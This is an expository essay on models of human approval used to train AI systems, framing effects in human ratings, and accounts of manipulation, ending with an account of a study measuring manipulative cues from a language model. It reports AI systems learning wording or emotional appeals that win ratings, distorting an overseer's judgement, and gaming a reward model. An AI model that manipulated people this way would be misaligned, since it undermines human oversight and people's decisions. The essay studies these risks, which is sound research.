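# Models of Human Approval: Framing Effects and Manipulation

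## How an AI system can learn to predict human approval

An approval model is a learned function that predicts how a person would rate an action or an answer. Developers use such models in training to steer chatbots towards answers that people rate highly, and some researchers have proposed AI agents that would consult an approval model before every action. People's ratings depend on what the system proposes, but also on how the proposal is worded, whether it flatters or alarms the reader, and the reader's mood. An AI system can influence these other factors without improving its proposal, so the designer faces an awkward choice about whether the model should take account of them.

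### Why predict approval instead of setting a goal

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so it needs a rule that scores its behaviour. Unlike games, most tasks do not come with such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success at either task as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation will often score well but do the job badly. Translation software has the same problem. Developers commonly score it by how similar its output is to a human translation, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists that score among the measures that yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

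People can usually tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, even if they could never write a formula for the difference. Leike and colleagues use this ability to train AI systems. The system learns what to achieve from the user's feedback and how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. They say this approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be no easier than giving it.

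Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had another reason, which concerns agents more capable than today's. He explained it in the 2010s in essays available on the website Arbital, including *Approval directed agents*. He argued that if designers give a sophisticated agent the wrong goal, the agent might never correct the mistake on its own. An agent guided by approval requires its designers to commit to much less in advance, because nobody has to decide what it should do in an unforeseen situation until that situation arises.

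Judging an action is also easier for a person than judging a whole future. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI system choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Enough investigation would reveal which one, but to steer the system well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the system knows and how long it has to think. A designer who wants to score entire futures, perhaps billions of years long, can't simplify the task in this way.

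### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano defines an approval-directed agent using a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano also sketches how the estimate might work if Arthur had a system that could assign a probability to any English sentence. For each available action, Arthur would ask the system how good Hugh would rate the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

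Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so we can imagine him spending hours, with assistants and powerful computers, on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), explains why people could not supply the ratings in practice. A single person entertains several plans a second, and an AI workforce large enough to matter would probably need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, more than any company could hire people to do. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for Hugh. Byrnes rejects the training methods that Christiano favoured but wants to keep the underlying idea, and the first difficulty he lists is what happens when the substitute's ratings differ from those the real Hugh would give.

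Christiano acknowledges that the proposal limits Arthur's performance. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge sets the limit. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even though they may not be. Arbital's *Act based agents* extends the point to a wider family of designs that serve a user's short-term preferences and have only as much foresight as the user. Christiano regards this limit as part of what makes them robust. He also claims that approval-directed agents fail gracefully and can avoid exploiting errors in Hugh's ratings, but these claims need separate arguments.

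Even a sincere and well-informed Hugh has to choose a rule for assigning ratings, and an approval model always predicts ratings given under some such rule. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge, puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to penalise risky behaviour itself, to make the ratings reflect the stakes, or both. Say that Hugh gives 0 to a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and 0.995 to a detour (invented figures). Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur now takes the detour, even though Hugh's knowledge and wishes are the same as before.

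### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can collect hypothetical ratings. Christiano considered an Arthur who learns from ratings Hugh has actually entered for past actions, but he felt less comfortable with that version than with the one that asks questions in English. In practice, developers have nevertheless trained AI systems on examples.

In 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots learned by trial and error while people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A neural network fitted to those choices supplied the robots' reward. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge the average pair. With 700 answers, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. With 900 answers, the researchers taught one robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task for which they had no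 reward function. They asked for comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

To turn comparisons into scores, they used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores that the model assigns to two options. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

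With r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, that comes to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368 ≈ 0.73.

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' points giving the odds of a win. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple model of choice. A person perceives each option's score plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the formula follows exactly. Such errors favour neither option, so anything that consistently shifts people's choices in one direction ends up in the fitted scores.

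Fitting the model means adjusting it to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of zero has no special meaning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

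*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to language models at scale with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which is an approval model that learns from human ratings or comparisons and then scores the outputs of another model in training. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting version. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

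The penalty for drifting is needed because a reward model can be wrong about outputs unlike those that people have judged. Christiano and colleagues had already seen this happen when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helped.

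Ouyang and colleagues also measured how well their reward models predicted labelers' preferences. The models picked the answer a labeler preferred about 72% of the time for labelers whose choices were in the training data and about 70% of the time for other labelers. Training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler would have.

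It was a guide to what those labelers preferred under those instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their labelers and researchers, and that the labelers were not the users who had written the prompts. They prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so an answer could plausibly win under one instruction and lose under the other. These ratings also differ from the approval Hugh would give after a few hours of thought. What follows depends a good deal on the gap between reported approval, the rating a person actually gives, and considered approval, the rating the same person would give with the relevant facts and time to reflect.

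Another difference is that Arthur would consult his predictions each time he acted, whereas developers use a reward model during training to shape another model's behavior.

*RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which output a number and can learn through the Bradley-Terry formula, and generative ones, which write out a judgement in words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes newer methods that adjust the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. With these methods, no one can inspect or correct the prediction of approval separately from the language model.

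In the basic version, a comparison records which option won but not why. Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with a question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred reply apologises, gives a reason and names a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say he was busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The preferred reply is both better advice and more polite, and the label does not show how much each quality mattered. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many of the winning answers in a dataset share a polite tone, a Bradley-Terry model may give politeness more weight everywhere, including where it is irrelevant.

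### The question in three parts

A manipulable factor is anything that affects reported approval and that an AI system can influence without improving the option. Examples include politeness, wording, emotional appeal, flattery, and the rater's mood and fatigue.

An approval model may need to include such factors, because they help cause the ratings it has to predict. But a model of what Hugh would say after long thought might be able to leave most of them out.

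A designer who includes them would have to measure whether the predictions become more reliable. The result could depend on which ratings the system is meant to predict and on how the data were produced.

Including manipulable factors, such as wording, in a model of human approval could make a system safer or more manipulative. If the model separates the effect of a plan's wording from the plan's merits, a designer might be able to discount the wording, but an AI system might also use the model's predictions to choose wording that wins approval. In the Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction, Christiano himself notes that a system trained on human ratings could come to propose actions that distort a person's judgement merely by being seen, and that some researchers think this problem is fatal to the approach.

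All three parts use the same invented example. Hugh rates two plans for the same task, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1. He sometimes reads a plan in plain wording and sometimes in emotive wording, but the plan itself stays the same. These ratings are his reported approval. He also rates each plan after a day's reflection with the relevant facts in front of him. This second rating stands for his considered approval, and it is the same whichever wording he saw first. The figures are averages over many occasions of ratings given directly on the scale, unlike Bradley-Terry scores. An approval model would learn from past data that contain only reported ratings. A and B are equally common in these data, but whoever wrote the proposals used emotive wording far more often for B.

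| Plan | Mean rating, plain wording | Mean rating, emotive wording | Mean rating after a day's reflection | Share of past cases in emotive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 20% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 80% |

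## Framing effects and emotional appeals in human ratings

Hugh rates plan A above plan B when both are worded plainly, but reverses the ranking when both are worded emotively. Psychologists call this a framing effect and have documented it for decades in surveys and laboratory choices. There is now some evidence, much of it thin, that it also affects the ratings people give to AI systems.

### What counts as a frame

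In the standard economic model, a person's choice depends only on the set of alternatives she faces. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a second input, the frame, which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway. A choice problem is then a pair (A, f), where A is the set of alternatives and f is the frame, and a choice function c assigns one member of A to every such pair. A framing effect occurs when changing only the frame, from f to g, changes the choice, so that c(A, f) differs from c(A, g).

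Salant and Rubinstein give the order of names on a ballot and a retailer's default option as examples of framing. They also describe a consumer who gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that product, and buys the one with the highest total. This consumer would buy a product with a weight of 2 and three advertisements over one with a weight of 5 and one advertisement, because the totals are 6 and 5.

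Hugh's two plans can each come in two wordings, which makes four frames. He picks A when both plans are in plain wording and when only A is in emotive wording, and he picks B in the other two cases. Someone who recorded his choices but not the wording would see him sometimes pick A and sometimes B, and might conclude that he hardly cares which plan he gets. Salant and Rubinstein prove more generally that if an observer can't see the frames, and nothing restricts how frames affect choices, then any pattern of varying choices could come from a person who responds to frames. They also consider a stricter rule for inferring preferences from choices, which ranks one option above another only if the person picks it in every frame. Under that rule, Hugh's choices rank neither plan above the other.

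The definition depends on what counts as "irrelevant". Salant and Rubinstein illustrate the need for caution with a matchmaker choosing a husband for a particular woman. Her identity would fit into the formula as f, and the matchmaker's choice would change with it, but it is not a frame, because a match with a different woman is a different outcome. Choices alone therefore can't show what counts as a frame, so someone has to judge which information is relevant.

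Salant and Rubinstein also count a deadline as a frame. But a deadline and a rater's tiredness are not part of how an option is presented, so it is clearer to keep the word "frame" for presentation and treat time pressure and mood as separate factors that can be manipulated.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which used short classroom questionnaires at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes. With the first, "200 people will be saved". The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose the certain programme and 28%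 chose the gamble.

Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. The gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain programme, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

The groups contained different people, so no individual student gave contradictory answers. But if the groups were alike, 72% of people would choose the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and 78% would choose the gamble when they are described as deaths. Those shares add up to 150%, so at least half of all people would have to switch from the certain programme to the gamble when the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman also found reversals in choices about money, both hypothetical and real.

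Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 36 groups of participants and found the effect again, but at about half its original size (about 0.60 standard deviations, down from 1.13). That corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 in the original. They tested several well-known psychological effects and concluded that replication depended more on the effect than on the sample or the setting.

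FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists four replications of the 1981 paper, all successful. That count overstates the support for the disease problem, because one of the four tested whether people value information more when they own it. Another, by Otterbring and colleagues in 2021, used the disease problem and found the framing effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

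### When responding to a frame is a mistake

Answering two versions of a question differently is a mistake only if the versions describe the same thing. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman define a requirement called invariance, under which a person should make the same choice for two descriptions if she would agree on reflection that they present the same problem. This applies even when she hasn't stopped to reflect. A violation shows that at least one of her answers is wrong, but changing either one would restore consistency.

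The psychologist David Mandel doubted that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will survive, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, and the students answered sensibly. Mandel suggested in his paper that the effect shrinks or disappears when the wording rules out this reading. Joe and Leif (2013) repeated the test in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persists with precise wording, so vague numbers are unlikely to be the main cause.

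Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) pointed out that the story also gives no reason why saving 200 people means losing the other 400. When they gave participants a reason, the framing effect disappeared. Many of the original students may not have noticed that the two descriptions were equivalent. That still counts as a mistake by Tversky and Kahneman's standard, but a fuller description can prevent it.

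The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that listeners can draw inferences even from exact numbers, because speakers don't choose between equivalent descriptions at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can infer that it probably was. Similarly, a doctor who says that nine in ten patients survive an operation, rather than that one in ten dies, may be hinting that she recommends it. A patient who leans towards the operation as a result has not obviously made an error. Such wording carries relevant information, so it is more than a frame by Salant and Rubinstein's definition.

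How much a listener can learn this way depends on how the speaker chooses words. If an AI system uses a phrase because similar phrases earned high ratings, the phrase is evidence about past ratings but not much evidence about the plan. Hugh may still interpret it as if it came from a candid adviser.

Emotional appeals are harder to classify because they direct attention. Salant and Rubinstein describe people who choose the best option according to the one consideration that the frame makes prominent. Suppose the emotive version of plan B dwells on families who will lose their homes if nobody acts. If the plain version doesn't mention this, the emotive version adds a fact. If the plain version mentions it in a clause that Hugh skimmed, both versions contain the same facts, but only the emotive one made him weigh a harm he cares about.

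Hugh's rating after a day of reflection helps show whether the emotional appeal misled him. Emotive wording raises his rating of B from 0.55 to 0.85, but he lowers it to 0.40 after reflecting, so the appeal misled him. Had he settled on 0.80, the emotive wording would have been the better guide, because the plain wording would have led him to underrate the plan. Plain wording is also a frame, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people have any preferences that don't depend on framing.

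Framing effects may fade over time. In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) study sellers who use framing to make a product more attractive, and argue that the added attraction is probably temporary. Buyers see the frame only at the point of sale, and according to the theories of cognition they draw on, less relevant or less frequent inputs fade faster from people's decisions. This argument may not apply as well to an AI assistant, which can repeat its framing every time a person talks to it.

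### Emotional wording and what people do

An emotional appeal can change how people feel without changing what they decide. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) reports an experiment with 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some participants read that they could protect themselves and others by following a set of precautions. Others read that they could endanger themselves and others by not following them. The main finding was that the warnings about danger made people more anxious, but they had little or no effect on people's attitudes or intentions.

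In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) tested emotional language from an AI agent. They recruited 344 people online to talk to a chatbot raising money for an animal welfare charity. The chatbot spoke either optimistically or pessimistically. Before the conversation, participants saw a happy AI-generated image, a distressing one or none. Afterwards they answered questions about the chatbot and the cause, and chose how much to give in a fictional donation.

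People trusted the optimistic chatbot more than the pessimistic one, felt closer to it, and thought it more benevolent and competent, but they did not give it more money. The images did not affect trust, and participants who saw no image donated more and reported more empathy than those who saw one. The results were surprising because earlier studies that Genç and colleagues review had generally found that distressing appeals raise donations, while cheerful ones mostly improve people's attitudes to the organisation.

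Nobody spent real money, so the lack of an effect on donations is weak evidence about charitable giving. The effect on trust is more useful because an approval model might learn from ratings of a chatbot. A model trained on people's ratings of this chatbot would learn to favour optimistic language, but one trained on their donations would not, even though both groups were considering the same charity.

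### Inconsistent ratings in AI training data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train AI systems may not express a preference. They sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a view the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it can change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, as when a rater misreads the answer. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is asked again in a different way.

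They propose to tell these apart by checking for consistency. A developer can show a rater the same item on two occasions, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare the rater's views on different items that involve the same value. These checks would not reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently if each applies their own understanding consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to PRISM, an existing collection of human ratings of chatbot answers that contains some repeated items. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of them, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. That count is hard to interpret because all but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had practically identical answers. In the other pairs, the rater may have had a good reason to prefer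 one answer.

The researchers then examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One person had rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified the pairs by interpreting the content, and they had selected them for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

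To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons across these pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
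|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For training a reward model, shifts in the average score matter more than changes in individual raters' scores. In the app pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their score drastically, but in both directions, and the average hardly shifted. With enough raters, a model would learn roughly the same score for either wording. In the reactor pair, the average fell by almost 15 points, and a model would learn that shift however many raters took part.

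The shift is a framing effect only if the two reactor requests are equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms". The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a rater could interpret as reckless engineering rather than sabotage. The Goldman Sachs pair is a stranger choice because one request asks which degrees senior executives commonly hold and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though equally harmless. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. The test also lacks a baseline. PRISM shows that people sometimes change their ratings of an identical item, so some of the swings in PluriHarms would probably have occurred even if the wording had stayed the same.

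The paper's most striking figures concern the effect of dropping inconsistent raters. To measure consistency, the researchers compared the spread of each rater's scores within one type of harm with the spread in random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. The abstract presents this gap as the shift produced by filtering, but removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

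Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority vote whether each request scored above 50 for harm. They report that restricting the panels to the more consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests (17 requests, according to an appendix). Restricting them to the less consistent raters flipped 11. Chance alone can change the verdict of such a small panel on a borderline request, and they don't report how many verdicts would flip if they dropped half of the raters at random.

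Neither figure measures sensitivity to wording. The consistency score compares a person's ratings of different requests, so it penalises someone who carefully separates mild cases of animal cruelty from severe ones. Someone who gives them all 95 would score well. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters look stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

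Finally, they surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the change was statistically significant for only one pair. They also report that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how two people could have moved the averages so far. The survey adds very little to the PluriHarms results, where the reactor pair remains the best evidence that wording can shift average ratings in AI data.

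This is limited evidence for a paper that describes inconsistency as systematic, but it does show that a single rating can be a poor guide to what a person thinks, at least for trivial or contested content. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings are sound, particularly when one answer is plainly better than another. They also accept that a varying preference can be worth learning. If someone chooses one answer over another in 75% of contexts, a model can reasonably treat this as a weak preference. They object to treating all variation this way, because some of it depends on the wording and some comes from people with no preference to express.

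### Raters under strain

Raters' working conditions might also affect their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who rate answers under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. An AI system trained on their choices would then learn to respond that way to other people.

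A simple calculation shows why this would matter even if only some raters were affected. Let p be the normal probability that a rater prefers the more validating of two answers, f the fraction of ratings given under strain, and d the amount that strain adds to the probability. The training data will then show a preference of p + fd. If a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain adds 0.15, an even split becomes 0.53. In Bradley-Terry scores, this gives the validating answer an advantage of

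ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge that advantage. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or d for the people who rate AI answers.

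Hiring more raters would not remove the shift of 0.03 if the new ones worked under the same conditions. Correlation between raters' judgements doesn't change the shift either, but it makes the average less precise, so adding raters improves the measurement less. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and assume a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

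The reasons to take the idea seriously come mostly from related jobs. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, some of whom work through the same types of contractor as preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is much less direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and they do not claim that strain has affected any particular model.

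They make five predictions. The most direct is that raters will prefer unconditional validation more strongly as they are exposed to more distressing content. Another is that affected models will be unusually validating when users write about trauma or loneliness, but not when users ask neutral factual questions. They assume that if a company had merely trained its chatbot to be friendly, the extra warmth would appear everywhere. This is debatable, since a company could also deliberately make its chatbot more comforting to people in distress.

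The hypothesis was still untested as of the paper's date, September 30, 2026. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to a public model, Tülu 3, at three successive stages of its training and sample five answers to each prompt at each stage. They would check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish prompts about distress from neutral ones. Even a clear success would not show that the raters' state caused the style, particularly as another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for part of Tülu's training. To test whether it did, researchers would need companies' private records of who rated what and after how much exposure, or an experiment that deliberately puts raters under stress, which would require ethical review.

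## How manipulation differs from legitimate persuasion

A developer might want an approval model to ignore manipulation or an AI system to avoid it. Either goal requires a way to tell manipulation from advice, since both can change a person's mind. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about what this definition covers, and some AI researchers doubt that anyone can specify the distinction precisely enough for a machine.

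Three invented cases help compare the proposals. Suppose Hugh's two plans are for protecting a town from floods, and an AI assistant is advising him. In the first case, the assistant tells him, accurately, that the last flood killed 30 people. In the second, it compliments him on his judgement and then recommends plan A for good reasons. In the third, it lists four real advantages of plan B but leaves out that B would send the water towards a neighbouring village. Everything the assistant says about the plans is true.

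### Four accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. Giving her reasons has failed, so he considers charming her, exaggerating, making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk or making her doubt her own judgement. People often call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. If we define manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, anyone who thinks manipulation is always wrong must accept the awkward conclusion that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence people.

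One idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, is too narrow. It would exclude all of Irving's methods, because Tonya still thinks about what to do when he nags her or makes her feel guilty. The clearest example of bypassing reason would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's cognitive or emotional weaknesses. Persuasion appeals openly to the person's power to decide, while coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. Under this definition, a manipulator doesn't have to create false beliefs. The paper discusses a message from Uber's app that tells drivers who are trying to stop work that they are $10 away from making $330. The driver can see the message and it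 may be accurate, but it exploits people's preoccupation with reaching goals, even arbitrary ones.

The legal scholar Alan Strudler offers the version of the idea that manipulation is hidden influence that is easiest to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. This suggests testing an influence by telling the person what is going on and seeing whether it still works. The main objection to the general idea is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but are hard to miss. The philosopher Radim Belohrad replies that the manipulator's intention may be hidden even when the influence is obvious.

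Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. On Noggle's account, a manipulator deliberately gives someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own standards for them. Irving tricks Tonya if he makes her more afraid than he thinks the danger warrants, even if he says nothing false. If he sincerely shares the exaggerated fear, he is mistaken but not manipulative. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this approach influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer thinks is appropriate.

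The remaining approach treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. This fits nagging and emotional blackmail, which make refusing unpleasant, but it doesn't fit lies that the victim is happy to believe. Some philosophers therefore combine several accounts, and a significant minority think that manipulation is too varied to define.

| Account | True but frightening statistic | Flattery before sound advice | Selective true facts |
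|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No: Hugh thinks about the figure | No: he still weighs the reasons | No: he reasons from what he has |
| Hidden influence | No, if the purpose is plain | Yes, if the praise sways him unnoticed | Yes: he can't see what is missing |
| Trickery | Only if the assistant seeks more fear than it thinks the risk warrants | Yes, if the assistant thinks the praise undeserved | Yes, if the assistant wants B to look better than it thinks B is |
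| Pressure | Only if the figure makes refusal hard to bear | Only if he feels he owes agreement in return | No |

The statistic is the hardest of the three to classify from the words alone. If the last flood happened two years ago and another is likely, 30 deaths should worry Hugh. If it happened in 1890 and the town has since moved uphill, the same sentence would frighten him more than the risk justifies. To tell these cases apart, a system needs an estimate of the risk and a standard for how much fear is appropriate.

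Flattery leads Hugh to the better plan, so any objection has to concern how he came to choose it. He might also be easier to sway next time, when the advice is worse.

Leaving out the neighbouring village looks like the plainest case of manipulation, but every adviser has to leave something out. Defenders of "nudges", subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, argue similarly that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so choosing the order deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train, who can't help bumping into other passengers but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, the assistant can't avoid selecting facts, but it could select them for their importance to Hugh's decision rather than for their effect on his rating.

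The trickery account is hard to apply to an AI system trained to win approval. Such a system could learn that a phrase raises ratings and have no view about how frightened Hugh ought to be. The hidden influence account is easier to apply because it depends mainly on what Hugh notices.

### Measuring manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) puts these ideas into measurable form. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested one of the company's own models, Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They argue that it always causes "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide, but causes "outcome harm" only if it works and the change is bad for the person.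 The flattering assistant might therefore cause process harm without outcome harm.

To measure the process, they counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's messages:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or maligning other groups
- casting doubt on other people and institutions
- casting doubt on the person's own perception

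To measure the outcome, they recorded whether people changed their beliefs or took an action that seemed to have real consequences.

Nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with arguments for one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal of persuading them towards one option. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

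In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a $1 bonus on their strategy. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus. The funds, the charities and the supplements in the health experiments were all fictional, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

In the policy experiments, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its messages when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal of persuading the participant. In simulated conversations, where another AI model played the participant, the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%. A third version of the model, told only to help the participant decide, used cues in 1.9% of its messages. A goal of persuading someone seems to be enough to produce some manipulation, although simulated participants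 may not behave like real ones.

The effect on people's beliefs was less tidy. Among participants who began on the opposite side, the share who switched was as follows, according to counts that Akbulut and colleagues report:

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

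In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. In health, the openly manipulative instructions made a significant difference, but the model with only a goal did no better than the cards. The researchers suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

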